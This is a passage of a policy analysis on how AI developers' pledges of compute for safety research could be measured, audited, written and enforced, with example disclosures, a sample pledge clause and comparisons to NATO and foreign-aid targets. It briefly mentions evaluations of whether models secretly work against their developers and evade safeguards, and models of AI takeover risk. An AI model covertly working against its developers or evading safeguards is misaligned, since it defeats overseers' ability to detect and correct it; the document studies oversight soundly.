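These rules make the classification harder to abuse but also make it a poor measure of safety effort. Westover and Sheffield say they aren't trying to predict whether each activity will improve capabilities, because the boundaries are too fuzzy. Some valuable safety research will be classified as capability work, and cheap safety research will hardly show up. Westover and Sheffield also suggest dropping the exemptions for safety, product development or both if experts can't agree on how to apply them. Without a safety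 exemption, the classification would no longer identify any safety research.

Suppose a developer pledged 10% of its R&D compute to safety, and an auditor applied these rules. If narrow safety activities came to 10%, outsiders could be fairly confident that the developer had kept its pledge. If they came to 6%, the other four percentage points might be in projects that served safety and other purposes, and outsiders would have to examine those projects to find out. The auditor would also have to report safety separately from product development, because otherwise the developer could count an app redesign toward the 10%.

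### Verified compute allocation disclosure

Verified compute allocation disclosure is a regular report of how a company uses its compute, checked by an outside auditor. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed it in November 2026. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) outlined the proposal, and Larsen and Dean described it in more detail a week later.

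The company would start by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record who started the job, when it ran, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours used. In one made-up example from the proposal, an employee uses 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to run a training script. The log would also include the code and datasets for research jobs, and the conversations for customer use unless the company has promised the customer not to keep them. Some entries would link to others, so an auditor could trace which jobs an AI agent launched or a monitoring system watched.

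The company would then convert its different chips into a single unit, such as the H100 equivalents that Epoch AI uses. Suppose safety researchers get 1,000 hours on H100s, and capability researchers get 1,000 hours on newer chips that do 2.5 times as much work per hour. Safety then gets half of the chip-hours but only 29% of the compute (1 / 3.5). Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their conversion ratios so that outsiders can check whether the reported figures account for such differences.

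Next, AI systems and people would classify each job. Larsen and Dean count a job as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, preparing training data, training more capable models, and using the company's own models for any of these. They admit the category has many edge cases, but think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from the compute it puts outside the category. The company would also estimate how many of its chips are idle, including spares and new racks it hasn't started using.

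Lifland says an auditor would then have to confirm that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other chips. He would like governments to support this work.

Finally, the company would publish its report, perhaps every two weeks. The report would include the allocation, the methods, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the company had classed as non-capability research, with larger projects more likely to be selected.

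These descriptions could help outsiders notice misclassified work. If 10% of the compute in that category went to capability research, a sample of 30 projects would have about a 96% chance of including at least one from that 10% (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the share was 2%, the chance would be about 45% in one report and 70% over two. However, outsiders would have to recognise a misclassified project from a short description that the company wrote.

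Lifland considers the public report less essential than the audit. A regulator could enforce a limit using private results, but a public pledge puts pressure on a company only if outsiders learn when the company fails to meet it.

### Reading an example disclosure

Larsen and Dean give two invented disclosures. The first is for a developer that isn't trying to slow down. The second, from their blog post, is for the same developer after it has moved compute away from capability research. The last row of the table is calculated from their numbers.

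| Use of compute | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Other R&D as a share of all R&D | 5.9% | 37% |

Even if its numbers were verified, the developer could advertise its safety share before the change as 4% of all compute, 5.9% of R&D compute, or 8% of all compute if classifiers count as safety. A reader with the full table could work out all three.

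The share of R&D compute is particularly easy to misread when a developer slows capability research. In this example, other R&D's share rises more than sixfold, from 5.9% to 37%, although its compute less than triples. If the developer had cut capability research to 19% of total compute and given every freed chip to customers, other R&D's share would still have risen to 17% (4 of 23 points) without any extra chips. Anyone checking a pledge to safety researchers should therefore look at how much compute they received as well as their share.

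### How accurate could an audit be?

A company could still mislead an auditor by misclassifying its work or by using hardware it hasn't disclosed. Larsen and Dean think their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because the slowdown itself would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6% by taking additional measures, even against a company that was trying hard to deceive them. (This number is unrelated to the 6% of R&D compute that Anthropic reported for safety.)

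The estimate is based on reasoning about a system that doesn't exist yet, and no trial on a real developer's records supports it. Larsen and Dean say they published their proposal relatively quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

Suppose the estimate is right and the 6% refers to a company's total compute. If an auditor found that capability research used 19%, the true figure would be at most about 25%, so the company would clearly have cut back from 64%. But a 6-point error is larger than the 4% for other R&D in the first disclosure, so the audit couldn't rule out that the company was doing no safety research.

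When the safety share is small, misclassified work would distort it much more than undisclosed hardware would. If the developer in the first disclosure had hidden chips equal to 6% of its declared total, its other R&D would fall from 4% of all compute to 3.8% (4 of 106 points). If it had misclassified the whole category, the true share would be zero. Someone checking a safety pledge should therefore spend most of their effort on what the safety projects do. That is also more practical, since 4% of a company's jobs are easier to examine than all of them.

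Physical measurements could confirm part of a company's disclosure. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current supplied to a chip to check whether the chip is doing the kind of work its owner declared, such as running a finished model rather than training one. This method could help an auditor check how a company divides its compute between serving customers and training models. It probably can't distinguish safety research from capability research, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests may use a chip in much the same way as training it to write better code.

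### Assessors inside the companies

Some outsiders should soon see much more of what happens inside AI developers. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its employees. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI announced the first four organizations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table's descriptions of their work come from that announcement and the assessors' own statements.

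| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Model internals, to help monitor and correct training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
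| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, without pay |

None of these tasks involves checking how OpenAI divides its compute, staff or money. An assessor might still learn about resources by accident, for example if a researcher mentions that their team can't get enough chips, as people familiar with the Superalignment team did in 2024. But Apollo says it can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell the public that it refused and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.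 Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. A similar record of every team's requests for compute would show whether OpenAI treated the Superalignment team worse than others.

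Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers agree that it falls far short. The access could improve, since the pilots are short and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

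In September, Anthropic wrote that evaluators from several organizations would monitor metrics such as its compute allocation and would have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators could test the 6% figure for July by recalculating it from the original logs or by measuring a week they choose.

OpenAI's principles for outside assessments include giving a developer time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use. But if safety researchers got too few chips last quarter, extra chips this month don't change that. An assessor checking a resource pledge should report on a period that has already ended, whatever the developer does afterwards.

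### Are people and money easier to check?

Developers have more detailed records of compute than of staff or money, because software has to schedule every job. An auditor could compare those records with chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use. The records show what ran and who started it, but an auditor needs the code, and sometimes an explanation from the researcher, to decide what a job was for.

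Headcounts are easier to check. Payroll and organization charts show who belongs to each team, and an auditor could interview 30 members at random about what they did last month. The interviews would probably reveal whether a company had filled a safety team with people who really worked on products. A false headcount would also be hard to keep secret, since everyone on the list would know their actual job. This method works less well for engineers who spend an afternoon a week on safety, because few companies record researchers' time that precisely.

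Money gets the most formal scrutiny because outside accountants must audit listed companies' accounts. But if those accounts have no separate category for safety, the audit doesn't show how much a company spends on it. To report a safety budget, a company would first have to define what counts as safety, which would raise the same disagreements over mixed research. Most of the money also goes to chips and salaries, so a separate safety budget would add little to an audit of compute and staff.

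Auditors would learn more from checking compute and staff together than from checking either alone. Suppose a developer reports that its safety compute tripled in three months while its safety team stayed at 100 people. The team may have started a compute-heavy experiment or begun using AI agents, or the company may have relabelled existing projects as safety work. An auditor who saw both numbers would know to ask what caused the increase.

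### Cost, secrecy and false precision

Developers already do part of the work these checks would require, though they could reasonably object that all of it would be expensive. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic has classified a week of its R&D compute. An audit that cost $20 million a year (an invented figure) would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's R&D spending, at its rate for the first half of 2026. The additional measures against cheating could cost far more, particularly if they slowed researchers' work. Checking a pledge to increase safety research may not require all of them, because a company has less to gain by exaggerating its safety research than by secretly breaking a limit on capability research.

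Secrecy is a harder problem because the logs would contain the names of unreleased models, the datasets behind them and some customers' conversations. Rivals would see only the published percentages, but if a developer's R&D share jumped in one fortnight, they might guess that it had started a large training run. Publishing quarterly averages would hide most such jumps and still be frequent enough to check a pledge that lasts several years.

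The sampled project descriptions may be more sensitive than the percentages. Daniel Tan, who writes about AI safety, suggested in May 2026 that developers probably have alignment research they can never publish because it is too close to secrets about how they train their models. If he is right, developers will be least willing to describe the borderline projects, which outsiders most need to examine. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could read the full descriptions and publish only the classifications, but the public would have to trust the auditor's judgement.

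Engineers are also working on ways for companies to share less with auditors. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a secure environment that would process a company's records and release only a disclosure in a format that the company and the verifier had agreed on. The company would need to be sure that nothing else was revealed, and the verifier that the disclosure was accurate. Both would use repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring so that neither had to trust the other's computers. This could suit rival countries as well as companies, but setting it up would take much longer than hiring an auditor.

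A third objection is that a number such as 5.9% looks more exact than it is. Developers might also start choosing projects because they count as safety research, and Larsen and Dean warn that this can distort a disclosure without anyone lying. The reports they propose would include an error rate and describe the methods, which would help careful readers more than people who only see a headline.

Comparing one company's reports over time avoids some of this trouble. Suppose a strict classification misses safety research that uses 3% of a company's compute, so the company reports 4% when the true figure is 7%. If it reports 8% a year later and the classification still misses 3%, the true figure is now 11%, and the reported increase of four points is correct. Comparing two companies is riskier, because one may do much more mixed research than the other, and the same rules would then miss a different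 amount at each.

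## How could a resource pledge be written so that it binds?

An auditor can check a resource pledge only if the company specifies an amount, the total it is a share of, and the period it covers. For the pledge to bind, the company also has to lose something if it falls short. OpenAI's 2023 pledge left most of this open. Researchers have since proposed several figures, and one economist has modeled what extra safety compute would cost.

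### How much should a developer promise?

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They described this as comparable to funding for capabilities. A one-third share is comparable only if capability research also gets about a third; if it gets the other two thirds, safety gets half as much.

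The short paper gives no calculation for its figure of a third of the budget. It also defines safety work broadly, including work to make models less biased and more reliable in new situations. Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute is a deliberately narrow count, so the two figures are closer than they look.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed legal minimums for how developers use their compute. At least 70% would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, so that companies could do little harm even if they misused all of that compute, and would rise once the rules seemed to work.

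Companies would have to publish the code and results of safety research done with the pledged compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used the compute for capability research instead would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals, so it would have little reason to cheat. However, safety researchers might avoid working with the company's newest methods, because publishing the work would reveal them.

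Larsen and Dean instead propose a cap on capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add about a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. Gan's formula for research speed gives a delay of about seven months if capability research falls from 50% to 15% of compute for 18 months. The estimates use different models and starting points, so the gap isn't surprising.

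A cap on capability research and a minimum for safety research have different effects. A developer could meet a 15% cap by giving every freed chip to customers and none to safety researchers. It could also meet a 25% safety minimum by taking the chips from customers, without slowing capability research.

### Who should give up the compute?

Gan asks whether extra safety compute should be taken from serving customers or from capability research. The model has one developer, which starts with the split described earlier (the "full speed" row in the table below). At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to go from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that dominates top human experts.

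A regulator divides the compute to minimize the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, subject to two limits. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the developer.

Some of the danger accumulates with each month spent at a given level of capability, and the rest with each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Safety knowledge, S, multiplies both kinds of danger by e^(−S), so adding about 0.69 to S halves all later danger. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total danger over the whole period. At full speed, H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

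Extra safety compute has diminishing returns. Half of the learning in Gan's baseline needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising that share from 5% to 14.8% therefore speeds up learning by only about 36%.

The table shows the main results. Except at full speed, every rule uses the whole 11.5% allowance for lost services.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
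|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant shares, customers pay | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, safety comes first | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |
| Constant shares, research pays | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

Taking compute for safety from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous level of capability, whereas taking it from customers doesn't delay any capability. At the allocation Gan examines, a unit taken from capability research reduces danger by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But it also delays better models and the day when capability research finishes and its chips become available for other uses.

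The choice therefore depends on what customers could do with those chips. If they could use all of them at once, their share would jump to 95%, they would lose a lot from delay, and they should give up chips for the safety research now. If they could use no more than 45%, as in the table's last row, they would lose little from delay, and capability research should give up chips as well. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after the work is finished.

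Gan also finds that if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, extra safety compute should come from it, however much compute customers can use. Anthropic's filing suggests that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that the extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

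### What the 51% depends on

Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and says the results depend on it. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the same approach reduces it to 14%. Gan also assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which makes safety research quite productive in the model. If the pause would cut it only to 50%, the best customer-funded rule leaves a risk of 58% rather than 51%.

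Other assumptions matter even more. In the baseline, danger ends when AI reaches the final level, and safety knowledge stays equally useful for stronger models. If safety research were a quarter as productive and the underlying danger stayed the same, the constant rule would only reduce the risk at full speed from 97.9% to about 96.8%. The model also assumes that a regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and enforce the split. These results are useful for comparing rules, but not for predicting how much safer a pledge would make anyone.

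Gan's results suggest that a developer gains little by waiting to learn more about safety research before committing to a share, unless safety work also advances capability. Gan tests 13 versions of how the research might work. In the ten where safety work doesn't advance capability, a constant share chosen in advance comes within 0.28 percentage points of the best constant share chosen with full knowledge. Where it does, the loss reaches 5.9 points at the main allowance, because an informed regulator would have known that safety work was speeding up progress and could have required more of it.

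When customers are paying, giving safety research a constant share of compute leaves a risk of 57.7%, against 51.0% when it gets most of its compute at the start. The early start lowers risk because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. Customers also lose less early on, because the models they miss out on are weaker.

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when AI is more dangerous and can help with safety research. Gan's preference for early safety compute assumes that this help is limited. In the model, safety's share rises relative to customers' share only if safety research becomes at least 3.16 times as productive over the period, and even that might not be enough. Nobody knows whether productivity will rise that much. A pledge could allow for both views by setting a minimum that applies from the first month and letting the company add to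 it.

### Three forms of pledge

A developer can promise safety research a fixed share of its compute, or a set ratio to the compute it uses for capability research. It can also promise to stop if a model crosses a threshold. If all R&D is either safety or capability research, a safety-to-capability ratio of one to three is the same as a quarter of R&D compute. The choice between a share and a ratio matters more when the share is of total compute.

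Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and gives 50 to capability research and 10 to safety research. It could describe the safety allocation as 10% of its total compute or as a one-to-five ratio of safety to capability research.

| Form | Capability research rises to 70 | Capability research falls to 20 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of total compute | Safety gets 10 | Safety gets 10 | Safety doesn't keep up in a race |
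| One to five | Safety gets 14 | Safety gets 4 | Safety shrinks when the developer slows down |
| Conditional stop | No change unless a model crosses the threshold | No change | The developer may pay nothing until stopping is hardest |

A pledged ratio of safety compute to capability compute is better than a pledged share of total compute at making a developer expand safety research when it expands capability research. The ratio is also easier to manipulate, because relabelling a capability project as safety research raises the safety figure and lowers the capability figure. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, with 10 for safety and 50 for capability research. Relabelling 5 capability units as safety would raise safety's share of the total from 10% to 15%, but would raise the ratio from 1:5 to 1:3.

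A commitment to stop if certain conditions are met doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as safety research. Bengio and colleagues wanted such commitments to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny. But stopping does not by itself fund the research that would make it safe to start again, so a developer also needs a resource pledge.

The two can also work together. The think tank IFP proposes giving companies incentives to move resources into wider use of AI or other less risky work if automated AI research passes a risk threshold. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), calls for safety to get 25% of compute by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more after that. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25% comes from the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety, which is a loose comparison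 because a reactor's containment building is closer to a safeguard than to research. But the score is public, so outsiders can see when models reach the trigger.

### A sample clause

The figures in this clause are illustrative. Ten percent of total compute would be roughly twice safety's share in Gan's starting allocation.

1. In each quarter, the company will give safety research at least 10% of all the compute available to it. The total includes rented and idle chips, converted to H100-hours, but not chips that cloud partners control.
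2. Safety research means work that aims to make AI less dangerous or better understood. The company must publish the code and results within six months, except for parts that the auditor agrees to keep private. Safeguards on products do not count.
3. The company calculates the 10% from the same quarter's total. If its own researchers cannot use all of the compute, it will offer the rest to outside safety researchers.
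4. The board's independent directors will appoint an outside auditor, who will publish the result within 60 days of the end of the quarter.
5. If the company falls short, it will deliver twice the missing compute within two quarters, on top of what it already owes. From the date of the auditor's report until it has done so, it will not start training a new frontier model.
6. The company may raise the 10% at any time. To lower it, the company needs the consent of the independent directors and must wait 12 months after announcing the change.

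The pledge is a share of total compute because an auditor can check that total against chip purchases and electricity use. If it were a share of R&D compute, the company could reduce its obligation by reclassifying internal work as customer service. The publication rule comes from the AI Futures Project, and the 12-month wait follows Kydland and Prescott's advice to make rules slow to change.

Suppose the company's compute grows by about 32% each quarter, tripling in a year from 100 units a quarter to 300. The table compares the clause with two versions that look similar.

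| Quarter | Total compute | 10% of the same quarter | 10% of the previous quarter | 10% of the starting amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 13.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 173 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 10 |
| 3 | 228 | 22.8 | 17.3 | 10 |
| 4 | 300 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 10 |
| Whole year | 833 | 83.3 | 63.3 | 40 |
| Share of the year's compute | | 10% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

The last column shows the shrinking share that made OpenAI's pledge smaller than it sounded. The column before it shows a shortfall that is easier to miss. A company might reasonably set its safety budget from last quarter's total, because it already knows that figure, but in a year like this one that budget would be almost a quarter smaller than promised.

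Growth also affects how large the penalty for late delivery must be. If the company delivers only 20 units in the fourth quarter, it is 10 units short, or 3.3% of that quarter's compute. If growth continues, it will have about 520 units two quarters later. Repaying 10 units would then take only 1.9% of its compute, so it would gain by being late. Repaying 15 units would take 2.9%, which is still less than 3.3%. Repaying 20 units, twice the shortfall, would take 3.8%, so it would no longer gain by being late.

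The ban on new training gives the company a stronger reason to provide the compute it owes quickly. Nobody receives money from the ban, so nobody has a financial reason to invent a breach. Companies would probably resist the ban more than any other part of the pledge. They might also object that a safety team can't triple its work in a year. But if the team grew by half, each researcher would have only twice as much compute as before, and outside researchers could use anything left over.

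### Two national spending targets

Governments have decades of experience with promises to spend a fixed share of income. In 2014, NATO's members pledged to spend at least 2% of GDP on defence within a decade, building on a guideline from 2006. Three members met the target that year, according to Fox Business' *How much are NATO member countries spending on defense?* Nine met it in 2020, six in 2021, seven in 2022 and ten in 2023. Fox Business counts 23 for 2024, while The Washington Times (2025) counts 18. By 2025 every member met it except Iceland, which has no armed forces and is not counted.

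In 1970, the UN set a target for wealthy countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark were the four countries that exceeded it in 2025, according to London Loves Business. The donor countries that the OECD (2026) tracks gave 0.26% of their combined income that year, down from 0.34% the year before. Aid had risen by 32.7% between 2019 and 2023, but the target didn't protect those gains. The United States cut its aid by 56.9% in 2025 and accounted for about three quarters of the total fall, according to IISD's *ODA in historic decline*.

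Better measurement doesn't explain why NATO's target did so much better. NATO collects figures under an agreed definition, counts payments rather than promises, and takes data on members' economies from outside bodies. But the OECD also publishes comparable figures on aid every year. Its definition of aid is somewhat generous, since donors can include the cost of hosting refugees at home during the refugees' first year. Those costs made up 13.2% of aid in 2025, according to Focus 2030. A developer could similarly raise its reported total by counting product safeguards as safety research.

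NATO's deadline doesn't explain much by itself either, because only seven members met the target with two years to go. Modern Diplomacy's *All NATO members meet 2% defence spending goal* (2025) instead points to pressure from Washington and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The invasion gave members new reasons to want stronger defences for themselves. People who depend on foreign aid can't put the same pressure on donors, and most of the benefit of aid goes abroad.

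Safety research that protects a developer's own products is closer to defence spending, while research on controlling much more capable future models is closer to foreign aid. If the comparison holds, a binding clause matters most for the second kind, and someone must have the power to enforce it. NATO's members have since agreed to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) projects that five will reach that level in 2026, so the next few years will show whether compliance outlasts the first shock.

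### Who could enforce the clause?

A regulator could enforce a pledge. Larsen and Dean recommend that companies start by putting their compute disclosures in the frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. A pledge in the same document would become enforceable too, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a large company could save far more than that by breaking the pledge. According to Gan, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If a company of this size pledged 10% of that spending, or $556 million, and delivered two thirds of it, it would keep about $185 million worth of compute.

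A new law could set a larger penalty or charge companies for the compute they use. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, suggests a hard cap on total R&D compute and a progressive tax on use below the cap. That would restrain research without guaranteeing safety teams any resources, unless the law exempted them or gave them the tax revenue.

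A developer could make the pledge binding without a new law by signing the clause as a contract with an independent research fund, which could sue over a shortfall. American courts often refuse to enforce penalties far above a reasonable estimate of the harm, and the harm from missing safety research is hard to estimate. The fund would therefore do better to ask for the missing chip-hours than for a large sum of money. The two sides could also agree to cancel the contract, so the fund's trustees would have to be independent of the company.

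Boards can act faster than courts, and they already have access to the records. At Anthropic, the trust that elects most of the board could choose directors who would defend the clause. But directors also have to worry about whether the company survives. Requiring their consent to change the clause would stop an executive from hastily weakening safety researchers' protection, but the board could still change its mind and agree to weaken it.

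The White House has given boards and auditors a larger role. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted four safety commitments, which Duball reported under the headline *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to "aim" to hold a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. The commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Gan notes that the September accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. A company making a resource pledge could ask the same auditor to check it.

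Securities law is better at making companies report honestly than at making them spend. Larsen and Dean want compute disclosures to move into companies' financial reports as soon as possible, because executives and directors who could be liable for false figures would check them carefully. However, a company that truthfully reported a cut from 10% to 3% would not have misled anyone, and some shareholders might welcome the cut. Anthropic would also need new accounts, since its filing describes planning compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

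These enforcers could make up for one another's weaknesses. Securities law could make the developer report its figures honestly, while a contract with an outside fund could stop the board from quietly dropping the clause.

### Does a spending target reward the wrong thing?

A developer could meet the clause without improving safety. Its safety team might run huge experiments just to use its chips, or choose easy projects that produce publishable results. This is Bromley and Powell's second gap, between what an organization does and the result it wants. NATO's target has the same problem, since a country can reach 2% by buying equipment it doesn't need.

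The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer that the government regulate risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's operations, and the government would set a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could then stay below the limit by withdrawing a misbehaving model or by using a safer but less efficient design, neither of which would help it meet a compute target.

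But this approach depends on assessors estimating risks accurately, and companies would press them for low numbers. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that a limit on near-term risk may not encourage long-term safety research. A spending target is most useful for that research because its results are hard to measure. If outsiders could measure them, they could pay for results and let developers decide how much to spend.

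Waste is also less of a worry than it seems, because once a company has to give the chips to safety research, it gains nothing by wasting them. It is more likely to choose safety research that also improves its products. The publication rule makes this less profitable, because rivals can use the results too, but it doesn't remove the temptation.

A company could reduce it further by letting outside researchers direct part of the compute, say a fifth of the 10%. Those researchers would have no products to improve, and the company would find it harder to claim that its own projects were the only useful ones.
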